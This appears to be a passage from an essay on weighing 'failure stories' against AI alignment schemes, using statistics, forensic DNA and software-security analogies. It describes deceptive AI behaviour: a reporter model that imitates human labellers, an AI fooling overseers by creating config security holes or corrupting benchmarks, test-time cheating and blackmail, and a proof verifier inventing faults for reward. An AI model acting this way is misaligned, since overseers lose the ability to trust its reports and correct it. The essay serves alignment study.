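A breaker who stops at the first story also gives up useful evidence. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends Ioannidis's formula to the case where at least *r* of *n* studies are positive. Suppose there are ten studies, each with a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and the prior odds that the effect is real are one to ten. If at least three studies are positive, the finding is 74 per cent likely to be true. If we know only that at least one is positive, the probability is 18 per cent.

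Suppose the breaker in the model makes all ten attempts and reports how many led to a story. A report of at least one story has a ratio of 2.0, at least two has 5.1, and at least three has 14.5. These ratios assume that the stories are separate. Moonesinghe and colleagues warn that selective reporting can produce "pseudo" replication, and a breaker can do the same by telling one story three times. The contest counterexamples that relied on human simulation overlap in this way, so three of them may be little more evidence than one.

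### The look-elsewhere effect

The model seems to support the rule that longer searches produce weaker evidence. Particle physicists follow a version of this rule.

A physicist looking for a new particle often doesn't know its mass. The particle would show up as a bump, an excess of events at one mass over a smooth background, so the physicist scans a range of masses for the biggest bump. Random fluctuations also make bumps, and a wider range gives them more chances to make a big one. Physicists call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. They express it as a *trial factor*, which is the chance that fluctuations alone would produce a bump this big anywhere in the range, divided by the chance that they would produce one at the mass where it appeared.

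Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a quick way to estimate it. For large bumps in the most common kind of search,

trial factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × N × Z.

Here Z is the size of the bump in standard deviations (σ), and N is the effective number of independent regions in the range. N is much smaller than the number of masses tested, because a fluctuation at one mass also shows up at nearby masses. In their example, with masses from 0 to 120, they estimated N at about 5.6 from just 100 simulated experiments. A 5σ bump then has a trial factor of about 36. They checked the method against roughly a million simulations, and it agreed well for large bumps.

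Breakers' attempts overlap in the same way. If a breaker's fifty attempts are mostly variations on a few ideas, they may be equivalent to closer to five independent attempts. In that case, finding a story is stronger evidence than the table shows for fifty attempts (a ratio of 2.4 instead of 1.08), and finding none is much weaker evidence (0.59 instead of 0.005).

The correction can be large. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a 5.9σ bump that ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered the Higgs boson, reported. Correcting for the whole range searched, from 110 to 600 GeV, reduced the significance to 5.1σ, a trial factor of about 100. The evidence was still strong after this correction.

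A trial factor measures only how much more likely a longer search is to produce the result by chance. A longer search is also more likely to find something real, and a likelihood ratio accounts for both changes. In the model, going from one attempt to ten makes a spurious story eight times as likely, but the ratio falls only from 2.9 to 2.0, because the breaker is also much more likely to find a real flaw. Dividing the weight of a story by the number of attempts would therefore discount it far too heavily.

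It can also be hard to say what counts as the search. Grosso and colleagues point out that a graduate student would count the range of masses in their own analysis, while the experiment's spokesperson might count every analysis the collaboration ran. A 3σ bump that impresses the student may therefore be unremarkable to the spokesperson. They recommend that anyone who reports a corrected figure state which "elsewhere" they used.

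The widest version of the problem is old. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would turn several into 4σ effects and hundreds into 3σ effects, which could explain why so many claimed particles had failed to hold up. Around then, a program called GAME hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to use it picked two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

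Readers of failure stories also have to decide whose attempts to count. Suppose fifty people each spend an afternoon looking for a failure story about a scheme, and the one who finds a story publishes it. That person can honestly report a single attempt, but anyone who saw the story because it was the one published should use the row for fifty attempts.

Physicists don't always apply the correction. If theory predicts a particle at one particular mass, they test only that mass, so there are no other masses to correct for. They also don't correct when they *exclude* a particle at a given mass, since whether it might have been at another mass has no bearing on whether it is at this one. Similarly, a builder who shows that a scheme avoids one specific failure doesn't have to discount the result because people also looked for forty others.

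Grosso and colleagues explain that Bayesian methods impose much the same penalty at a different point. A Bayesian who doesn't know the particle's mass has to spread the prior probability over the whole range, which leaves little at any one mass. They conclude that the effect comes from asking whether there is a signal somewhere in this range. If someone asks a different question about the same search, the penalty may disappear.

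### The dispute over DNA databases

Police compare DNA from a crime scene with a database of 1,000 people, and exactly one person matches. The chance that an unrelated person would match is one in a million. Is this match weaker evidence against that person than if the police had suspected them from the start and tested nobody else?

*Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1996 report on DNA evidence, treats a match found by searching a database as weaker evidence. If you toss 20 coins and they all come up heads, which happens about once in a million tries with fair coins, you should suspect the coins. But if you repeat the experiment often enough, you will eventually get 20 heads even with fair coins. The council therefore recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of people in the database. With 1,000 people, this turns one in a million into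 one in a thousand.

*The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) recounts how the statistician Anders Stockmarr reached the same figure in a different way in 1999. The data had suggested the hypothesis "this suspect left the DNA", since nobody had heard of the suspect before the search, and Stockmarr thought it improper to test a hypothesis chosen that way. He replaced it with "someone in the database left the DNA", which the police could have written down before the search, and found that the match had a likelihood ratio of 1,000 instead of a million.

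Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, had argued that the match is slightly *stronger* after a database search. The suspect matches, exactly as in the ordinary case, and the search has also ruled out 999 other people. They gave several arguments against the discount:

- If a database held everyone on earth and exactly one person matched, that person would certainly be the source, yet a search of that database was bound to find a match. By the logic of the discount, the match would be worthless. (The council made an exception for searches of a whole population.)
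- Suppose a weak eyewitness identification leads the police to a suspect, who then turns out to match. In another case, the database produces the match and the police find an equally weak eyewitness afterwards. The two juries hear the same evidence, so it would be odd for them to weigh it differently.
- A defence lawyer could demand that the police search a large database for other matches. If they found none, the lawyer could claim that this failure had weakened the case.

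Balding and Donnelly agreed that the odds for "someone in the database" rise much less than the odds for this suspect. But they thought a court had no reason to care, because the people in the database are "not collectively on trial".

Both calculations can be right. Suppose, for example, that the crime took place in a city of a million people, all equally likely to be the source before the search, and that the 1,000 people in the database all live there.

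| | This suspect is the source | Someone in the database is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the search | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 999 |
| Likelihood ratio of a single match | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Odds after the search | about 1 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |

Only one person in the database matched, so after the search the two hypotheses are equivalent and their final odds must be equal. The ratio for the suspect is about a thousand times as large as the ratio for the database because the suspect's prior odds are about a thousand times smaller. It would be a mistake to combine the prior odds for one hypothesis with the ratio for the other.

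The answer of about 50 per cent makes sense because we would expect about one other person among the 999,000 outside the database to match by chance. Balding and Donnelly accepted this. The DNA evidence is as strong as ever, but there may be no other evidence against the suspect, so the overall case can be weak.

Storvik and Egeland found a similar reconciliation using error rates. In this example, a search has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a single match with the wrong person. That chance is low mainly because most searches find nobody. Among searches that end in a single match, half identify the wrong person. They argue for calculating the error rate only among cases that come to trial, where it equals the Bayesian probability that the suspect is not the source. Readers of failure stories are in much the same position as the court when they hear only about searches that found something.

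### "This story is true" and "the scheme has some flaw"

A failure story also raises the questions of whether that particular failure would really happen and whether the scheme is flawed at all. The length of the search affects the two answers differently.

Suppose a breaker lists 100 possible failures before investigating any. Half of all schemes are sound, and each flawed scheme has exactly one of the listed failures, with every failure equally likely. After investigation, a real failure always looks plausible, and a spurious one looks plausible 1 per cent of the time. The breaker investigates all 100 and finds exactly one plausible story, number 37.

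If the scheme is flawed, the breaker ends up with exactly one plausible story when the other 99 all fail, which has probability 0.99⁹⁹. If the scheme is sound, any one of the 100 stories could be the only plausible one, which has probability 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹. These are equal, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the reader's probability that the scheme is flawed should stay at 50 per cent.

Before the search, however, the chance that failure 37 was real was 1 in 200. Now it is 1 in 2, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 199. The reader has learned nothing about whether the scheme is flawed, but now knows almost everything about where the flaw is if there is one.

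A builder deciding what to fix should start with number 37, and needn't discount it even though the breaker tried 99 others. Someone deciding whether to trust the scheme has learned nothing yet. Both could make the same mistake as people in the DNA dispute. The builder could dismiss the story because a search of 100 was likely to turn up something, or the other person could treat a ratio of 199 as evidence that the scheme is bad.

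The comparison with DNA has limits. Somebody certainly left the DNA at the crime scene, but a scheme may have no flaw. Testing everyone on earth therefore has no simple equivalent, because even if the breaker could list every possible failure and only one looked plausible, that one might not be real. A scheme can also have several flaws, in which case ruling out one story raises the probability of the others less than ruling out a suspect would.

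In the same example, the person deciding needs a test of number 37 that a spurious story would be unlikely to pass. They don't need to know more about the 99 rejected stories, because with those ruled out, the scheme is flawed if and only if number 37 is real.

### Reports from people who choose what to report

The calculations above assume that the reader knows what kind of search produced a report. Usually the reader has only the breaker's account of the search, and the breaker chose what to include.

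Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a speaker who says only true things but selects which true things to say. A coin is biased, and it is equally likely to land heads two times in three or one time in three. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? Yudkowsky's essay answers that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Three possible rules give very different results:

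- The speaker decided in advance to report flips four, six and nine, whatever they were. Each head doubles the odds, so the probability is 89 per cent.
- The speaker looks for three heads to report and picks them at random if there are more. Even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten flips 70 per cent of the time, so the probability is only 59 per cent.
- The speaker reports every head. The other seven flips must then have been tails, and the probability is 6 per cent.

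The listener hears the same words each time, but should update on the fact that a speaker following a certain rule said them. A breaker who announces one line of attack and then reports the result is like the first speaker. One who keeps looking until there is something to report is like the second. One who reports every attempt, with a single success near the end, is more like the third.

It also matters when the speaker stops. Yudkowsky's example is a clever arguer hired to persuade you that a box contains a diamond. In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, he says your confidence should rise with each point the arguer makes, then drop sharply at the word "Therefore", because you now know there are no more points. Another commenter adds that if lightning struck the arguer in mid-sentence, you should learn nothing from the lack of further points. So if a breaker worked on a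 scheme for months and handed over one thin story, how much you learn from that depends on whether they ran out of ideas or funding.

*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* gives this a statistical form by treating each argument as a random data point and allowing for the speaker leaving some out. A weak argument for a claim can then rationally lower the listener's confidence in the claim, since a speaker with a better argument would presumably have used it.

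Some readers go further and ignore such speakers altogether. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky writes that a conclusion the arguer wrote down before looking at the boxes is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. This is right about the conclusion, but the arguments for it can still carry information. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) replies that it's hard to argue convincingly for many false claims, so a convincing argument is usually some evidence that the claim is true. In the model, f is less than 1, so even a breaker who is determined to find a story can't always find one.

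Yudkowsky warned against using selection to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who hears only one side of an unfamiliar question should worry about what the speaker left out, but someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to think the speaker is hiding more of them. A builder who has spent a year on a scheme usually knows the best arguments for it. They can fairly say that the breaker searched for a long time and was likely to find something, but they still have to find out whether the story is true.

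## Can checking a story make up for how it was found?

In mathematics, a counterexample counts in full however long somebody searched for it. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, as part of a more general claim, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to search for such sums and found

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

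Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which anyone can confirm with pencil and paper. The computer may have tried millions of combinations first, and Lander and Parkin may have badly wanted Euler to be wrong, but the equation is true either way. If Euler had been right, no search could have found it, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is zero and the length of the search doesn't affect the ratio.

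Checking a failure story would do the same if no spurious story ever passed the check, but real checks are imperfect. Suppose that reviewers in the last section's model put every story through one more check, which 90 per cent of real stories and 10 per cent of spurious ones pass. Each attempt then has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a spurious story that survives, down from 5 per cent, and a 9 per cent chance of producing a real one that survives, down from 10 per cent.

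| Attempts | Ratio for a story without the check | Ratio for a story that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 19 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 13 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

After fifty attempts, a story raises a reader's credence from 50 per cent to 82 per cent if it has been checked, but only to 52 per cent if it hasn't. Checking slightly weakens the evidence from a search that finds nothing, since ten such attempts have a likelihood ratio of 0.39 instead of 0.35.

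The last row shows the limit of checking. If a check stops nine in ten spurious stories, the breaker has to search about ten times as long to get one through, and a breaker with enough time can do that. The table also assumes that the check's mistakes are independent of the first reviewers' mistakes. If the first reviewers accepted stories because they sounded reasonable, and the second check only tests for the same thing, many more than 10 per cent of the spurious stories will pass.

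The value of checking a failure story depends on how often a spurious one would survive the check. Reviewers can ask the breaker to fill in the details, consider whether the same story would also rule out a scheme that works, or ask to see the failure happen.

### Filling in the details

Christiano's story about an AI that models the world as atoms shows what this test can do. He found a contradiction in the story and repaired it by dropping the claim that the AI simulates everything in detail. The failure depended on a different claim, that the AI's concepts differ from people's, so that is the part for a reader to examine next. But the repaired story should also count as another attempt, since Christiano would presumably have kept the first version if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

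Most details of a story don't matter. Christiano and colleagues point out that a test case needn't specify who is president in 2024, because that has no plausible bearing on whether a training strategy works. For the SmartVault, they specified how the predictor works internally and how the people who label the data answer questions. Their guiding principle is that "it should always be possible to get more precise if needed". They say they very rarely need full precision before they feel they know who will win the round.

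Most failure stories imply that their steps could be spelled out in more detail, but reach readers before anyone has tested this. A reader can test it by choosing a step and asking for more detail. It is better for the reader to choose, because a breaker will naturally elaborate the steps they understand best. If one of a story's ten steps is false, a reader who examines three at random has a 30 per cent chance of examining the false one.

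A story about a dishonest reporter has to show that the model understands the question and knows its answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues give signs of each. A model understands a term well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about that term. It probably knows its answer is wrong if it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. The SmartVault story meets both conditions, because the predictor has to foresee the fake diamond to predict the video.

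Christiano gave examples of how he would add detail to another story, in which an AI trained on human feedback learns to fool the people who give the feedback. The AI might set configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or developers might train it to design a computing cluster, and it might corrupt the benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance. Experts could say much more about these details than about the general claim that the AI fools people. A security engineer could say whether such files and emails are possible, and someone who runs clusters could say whether the benchmarks are open to tampering.

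He expects stories to feel stranger as they become more concrete, and he doesn't count that against them until they contradict a clear assumption about the world. He then wants the assumption written down, and he may adopt it and discard every story that violates it. Even a story that fails can be useful, because it shows the builder what the scheme relies on.

Christiano compares the search for failure stories to the way computer scientists study algorithms. A theorist might begin with a vague hard case, such as a network of two dense clusters with only two links between them, and explain why an algorithm would be slow on it. The theorist could list every point and link in the network, whereas nobody could specify a story about the world that completely. Christiano thinks this is mostly a difference of degree, since theorists seldom write out the whole network either.

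He is probably right about how theorists spend their time, but the difference matters when people disagree. Theorists who disagree about the network can write it out and run the algorithm, while reviewers who disagree about how a future model would represent diamonds have no such test. Christiano notes that a breaker can sometimes make part of a story completely precise, for instance by specifying the formal language a model reasons in and the order in which it looks for proofs, then showing that this leads to misalignment in a toy scenario. Reviewers can check that part almost as reliably as an equation, but they still have to judge whether real training would produce such a model.

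### Would the same story condemn a scheme that works?

Filling in details tests whether a story is coherent, but a coherent story may still have nothing to do with the scheme it is supposed to refute. Shah's template has this problem because it works equally well against every scheme.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raised a similar concern in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He and Demski were discussing whether training might produce a network that models its own training process and pursues a good score for its own sake. Demski suggested that a very large network might contain, even in its random starting state, small subnetworks that already do this, alongside others that do what the developers want. Training would then have to tell them apart. Turner replied that one could make this argument against "literally any loss function", even a hypothetical perfect one.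 (A loss function is the formula that scores a model's errors during training.)

Turner thought the argument was wrong, but he wrote that its sweeping conclusion didn't reduce its credibility at all. He just didn't think Demski believed the conclusion. Another commenter was happy to believe it, and suggested it might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is hard.

Both reactions are reasonable, because an argument that rules out everything may be correct. Conservation of energy rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine, and none of them work. But an aerodynamic argument that ruled out bumblebees along with a new aircraft would contain a mistake, because bumblebees fly. To tell the two kinds of argument apart, we need an example of something that works. Nobody has a scheme that is known to align systems more capable than people, so critics of an argument about such systems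 have no counterexample.

A partial substitute is to assume that a scheme works and check whether the failure story still applies. If no plan could ever fool the people labelling the SmartVault's data, during training or afterwards, the human simulator and the direct translator would always give the same answers, and the breaker's story would no longer apply. The story therefore depends on some plans being able to fool people, so the builder knows which weakness to work on. The subnetwork argument depends much less on how good the loss function is, since a network that optimizes only for low loss will score well on any loss function.

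The argument may not apply to everything, though. In the same exchange, Demski wrote that shaping networks properly would probably require loss functions that depend on a network's internals and not only on its outputs. Such a function could in principle pick out the right network, although he didn't fully expect this to work. If it can, the argument counts only against loss functions that use outputs alone, which makes it more useful than an argument that counts against everything.

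Turner also objected to the argument's content. He said that a small number of updates early in training could strengthen any of a huge range of motivations, and that the argument doesn't explain why the one it picks should win. Christiano challenges his own stories in the same way when he looks for another model that training would find more easily. This kind of challenge can succeed even when the argument's scope can't settle the matter.

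How much a universal argument should count depends on the decision. It has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone choosing between two schemes, because it applies to both. If it is sound, it may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to train a powerful system at all. Even then, it isn't evidence from the search, because the breaker could have written it before reading the proposal.

### Asking for a demonstration

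Computer security researchers have a slogan for people who announce vulnerabilities without demonstrating them: "proof of concept or get out", usually worded more rudely. A proof of concept is a working demonstration of an attack. Some critics of arguments about AI risk want the same rule for failure stories. They point out that people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, so anyone who wants a reputation for foresight has reason to list everything that might go wrong.

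A demonstration also shows how serious a flaw is. Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. The early demonstrations were slow and difficult, which suggested that few attackers would bother. Meltdown, which exploits a shortcut that processors take to save time, came with a demonstration that read passwords out of another program. Written descriptions alone might have made the two flaws sound equally alarming.

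Defenders of failure stories reply that the slogan applies only to claims about specific flaws. If a breaker tells a developer that the login page has a particular flaw, the developer can fairly ask to see it. But if the developer claims to be 99.99999 per cent sure that their software has no serious flaws, a sceptic can doubt this without demonstrating one, because even the richest software companies, with their large security teams, still have to issue patches every month. In the last section's terms, a demonstration supports "this story is true", whereas the sceptic needs only a non-negligible chance that "the scheme has some flaw".

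The critics answer that software has decades of recorded failures and advanced AI has no such record. The defenders think it reckless to wait for one, and say that prisons, rockets and existing neural networks have already produced plenty of mistakes nobody saw coming. I think the defenders are right, but a history of unforeseen failures is only a good reason not to be nearly certain that a new scheme is sound. It doesn't support any particular failure story, and a breaker who has named a flaw can't defend the claim by pointing out that most complicated systems have flaws.

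Security engineers don't always wait for a working attack before treating a bug as a security problem. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has treated crashes that showed signs of memory corruption this way, presuming that somebody could exploit at least some of them with enough effort. Critics can fairly reply that Mozilla's engineers know roughly how often such a crash is dangerous, because researchers have turned many similar crashes into working attacks, while people who try to break alignment schemes have no comparable count.

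The best counterexample to the slogan comes from cryptography. By 2006 researchers were holding a conference on codes that could withstand quantum computers, although the most impressive demonstration of the threat was a quantum computer that had factored 15 into 3 × 5. They were right to take the threat seriously, because Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, came with a mathematical proof, so anyone could check that a large enough machine would break the codes then in use. The only uncertainty was whether and when someone would build one. A breaker doesn't need a demonstration if reviewers can check the story in another way that is just as strict.

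One proposal is to require demonstrations of the failure in stages, first in a toy system and then in a more realistic one. A breaker would lose credit if the failure kept disappearing as the tests became more realistic. This is fair when the story implies that the failure should appear in the more realistic system. But the failure in the SmartVault story requires a model that represents the world better than people do and can also predict what people will believe. A small model may answer honestly only because it isn't good enough at predicting people. A breaker should therefore say in advance how capable a model has to be before the failure appears. Otherwise they can dismiss every negative result by saying that the model was too weak.

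### Stories that fit any observation

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse some well-known failure stories of having this defence built in. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and open by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give advanced AI alien preferences and that such an AI would kill everyone.

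Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and they say this one doesn't. They agree that asking for evidence from a superintelligent system would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behaviour by existing models, such as cheating on coding tasks and attempted blackmail in a test, and write that these look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. However, they say good behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to seem friendly.

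Barnett and colleagues object that one could explain away anybody's good behaviour like this. Someone who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, and the cookies fit both theories. We dismiss the second because we have no specific evidence for it, and Barnett and colleagues think we should dismiss hidden malice in AI systems for the same reason. They also argue that the bad behaviour on the list is human rather than alien, since people cheat and blackmail too.

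A common reply to this charge is that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. Suppose three people are watching a fire in a room with a dog in it. One expects the fire to spread and kill the dog, another expects it to spread but somehow spare the dog, and the third expects it to go out. As the room gets hotter, the third person turns out to be wrong. The other two both predicted the heat, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. In the same way, people who warned of catastrophe from general AI made a testable prediction against those who thought such AI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes. But they and the people who expected the same technology with a happier ending made no testable predictions against each other.

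Some critics of this reply deny that falsifiability is symmetric. An undated prophecy that someone will return can survive any number of days without a return, while a single return would refute anyone who denied it. Defenders answer that each day without a return is a little evidence against the prophecy, if the prophecy implied some chance of a return that day. If it implied no chance of a return on any day so far, those days don't count against it, but nothing that has happened counts in its favor either.

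Suppose a theory of hidden bad motives gave a 30 per cent chance that researchers would by now have seen certain kinds of misbehaviour, and a rival theory gave 10 per cent. Seeing the misbehaviour would multiply the odds in favour of the first theory by a likelihood ratio of 3, and not seeing it would multiply them by 0.78 (70 per cent divided by 90 per cent). Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat bad behaviour as much stronger evidence than good behaviour, but if bad behaviour supports their theory, good behaviour must count against it to some degree. They call the evidence from good behaviour weak, which is consistent with this, but the book's defenders should estimate how weak it is, given that millions of people use these systems every day. The claim that the misbehaviour is "human" introduces a different rival theory, which may have predicted the same cases, so the list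 of cases may do little to favour hidden bad motives over that rival.

The cookies don't change the odds that the colleague is a poisoner. We trust the colleague because we have met thousands of colleagues and hardly any poisoners. Nobody has that kind of experience with systems more capable than people, so we can't use the example to set the starting odds for them. The two sides disagree mainly about those starting odds, and calling either theory unfalsifiable can't resolve that.

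Christiano's failure stories are designed to fit all the training data, because a breaker who described a model that behaved badly in training would lose the round. The fact that a story is consistent with good behaviour in training is therefore not an objection to it. In the SmartVault story, though, the two reporters differ on plans that would fool a person. Developers could arrange cases in which they know the truth and the labellers don't, as the trusted operator of the vault did, and see which way a model answers. If a breaker can't describe any case in which the good and bad models would behave differently, even a hypothetical one or one that would be hard to arrange, Barnett and colleagues' charge applies in full.

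### Measured false alarms

Nobody has measured how often a breaker's story about an alignment scheme is spurious, and the arguments so far don't establish it. Researchers have measured something similar for computer code and mathematical proofs, where machines now do much of the breaking.

In an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model based on GPT-4 to write critiques of code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). So that they would know some of the errors in advance, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The programmer who had inserted a bug then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated whether each had caught the bug and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.

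The model caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, although the programmers typically spent about fifty minutes on each example. It also invented far more bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that the models that invented the most bugs were also the most likely to catch real ones. In the search model's terms, f and g rose together.

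McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust the balance between catching bugs and making false claims. For each piece of code, their system generated 28 candidate critiques and selected the one with the highest score, which was an estimate of quality plus a bonus for each passage the critique flagged. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for improving the training of other models. Programmers who edited the model's critique produced fewer false claims than the model alone, though more than programmers working without it, and they often deleted the model's comments. Human checking therefore removed some of the model's false claims, but not all.

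The same study shows that it is hard to measure how often a critic is right. The critic reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated a "flawless" answer that badly only 6 per cent of the time. The critic evidently found things that people had missed. However, the reviewers who saw its critiques had just read an argument that the answer was bad, and the experiments on explanation described earlier suggest that this could have influenced them. McAleese and colleagues noted that reviewers may struggle to validate obscure claims, which is one reason they used inserted bugs.

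The models in that study are now old, but a similar problem appeared in a more recent system for checking mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded the verifier only for matching a mathematician's score. It could therefore earn the full reward by correctly giving a flawed proof a low score while inventing the faults it listed.

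Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score. They then rewarded the verifier for satisfying this check as well. The average quality rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so the rise is weaker evidence than it looks. A model trained to satisfy a judge will usually get better marks from that judge, whether or not it has improved by other standards.

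Later versions of the system use the second check to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier reads each proof several times, independently.
2. If a reading reports a fault, the meta-verifier examines the report several times, and the report stands only if most of these examinations confirm it.
3. The system looks at the readings that gave the proof its lowest score. If enough of them stand, the proof gets that score.
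4. If no reading produces a legitimate fault, the proof gets full marks.
5. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to a mathematician.

This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues write that it agreed well with experts in quality checks. The verifier reads a proof many times, which makes it more likely to find a real fault. The procedure relies on the second check to keep the extra readings from causing good proofs to be rejected, because Shao and colleagues observed that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. For the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 readings or it ran out of rounds. If each reading had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a correct proof would pass all 64 less than 4 per cent of the time. But the system had dozens of candidate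 proofs to choose from, so some of them passing doesn't establish that the false-alarm rate was much lower.

### The curl project's flood of reports

Both experiments took place under controlled conditions. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, has had to deal with breakers outside such conditions. It began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019, and during 2025 and early 2026 it received a large number of worthless reports that people had written with AI.

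Daniel Stenberg, who started curl and still leads it, closed the bounty on 1 February 2026. LWN's *Stenberg*, a notice on a Linux news site, quotes his complaint that many reporters "try too hard to twist whatever they find" into a critical vulnerability. These reporters were determined to break curl and had money at stake, and a language model let them produce plausible-sounding stories with almost no effort. Stenberg wrote that the bad reports sometimes took a long time to debunk, so even with the source code open, checking a story could take far more work than producing it.

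Closing the bounty didn't stop the bad reports at once. In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, one of his weekly emails, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were arriving but some were still AI-written junk. According to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, worthless reports stopped being a problem when the project returned to the HackerOne platform in March, although almost every report now involved AI to some degree. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of the same post, reports that the project was confirming about 15 to 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities, the same share as before the flood, while receiving twice as many reports.

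Most of the five reports in six that go unconfirmed now seem to describe real but minor problems. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* Stenberg counted seven new reports, of which the project confirmed one. He described the reports' quality as high and wrote that they tended to concern issues the team judged to be "just bugs", or places where the documentation was unclear. These reporters had overestimated the importance of what they found. A confirmed share of 15 per cent can therefore mean that most reports are invented, or that most describe real problems but only a few affect security. Anyone who estimates f from such a figure has to decide whether a real but minor problem counts as a false alarm.

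An expert's review gave a similar result. In early June a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl's code and listed 22 issues. The engineer presumably used OpenAI's models, since the firm was working with OpenAI. Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that the project was treating one of the 22 as a confirmed vulnerability, and that eighteen vulnerabilities were waiting for publication with the next release, up from thirteen a week earlier.

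By late May the project was getting more than one report a day. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that this was four to five times the 2024 rate, that the quality was "way higher than ever before", and that he was working more than he ever had. One report a day for a year, with 15 per cent confirmed, would produce about 55 vulnerabilities, roughly in line with the total of nearly 50 that daily.dev gives as a possibility for 2026. Stenberg has since announced that from 26 October 2026 people should report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and the project will keep only the serious ones private.

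It isn't clear why the reports improved. The project removed the payments and changed platforms twice within two months, while AI tools were getting better. But the maintainers could tell that the reports had improved, because they could read the code, run it and see whether the flaw was there. They didn't need to know how a report came about, such as whether the reporter had asked a model once or a thousand times.

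### Claims about a model nobody has built

People who review alignment schemes can rarely check a story this way. Code and proofs already exist when the breaker starts, so a reviewer can look at the line in question, but a story about a future model concerns something nobody can run yet. The false-alarm rates for code critics and curl reports are therefore no guide to the rate for such stories. A second check might also be less effective than it was for DeepSeekMath-V2, which started with thousands of competition problems and mathematicians who could say whether a fault was real.

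In an essay on whether AI systems could do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is optimistic about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and less so about conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Most failure stories are conceptual work. Carlsmith also observes that people already disagree about which alignment research is good.

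Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. He thinks most real evaluation mixes the two, and that the process matters more as people become less able to judge the output. A reader can check an equation between fifth powers without knowing how it was found. But if reviewers can only judge whether a story is plausible, they need to know how long the breaker searched, how many versions failed, and what the breaker stood to gain.

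Most stories contain some claims of each type, so applying one discount to the whole story would be too crude. In the SmartVault story, we can show by simple logic that the human simulator and the direct translator score equally well when every label is correct. Researchers can train small models to see which of the two reporters training tends to produce, though the result might differ for a larger model. Nobody can yet check whether a predictor far more capable than people would have concepts so unlike human ones that honest translation is harder than imitation. A breaker who needed many attempts to make the story work probably had the most freedom to adjust that last claim, so the discount for a long search should apply mainly to it.

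## Does the selection effect matter if a scheme must survive every story?

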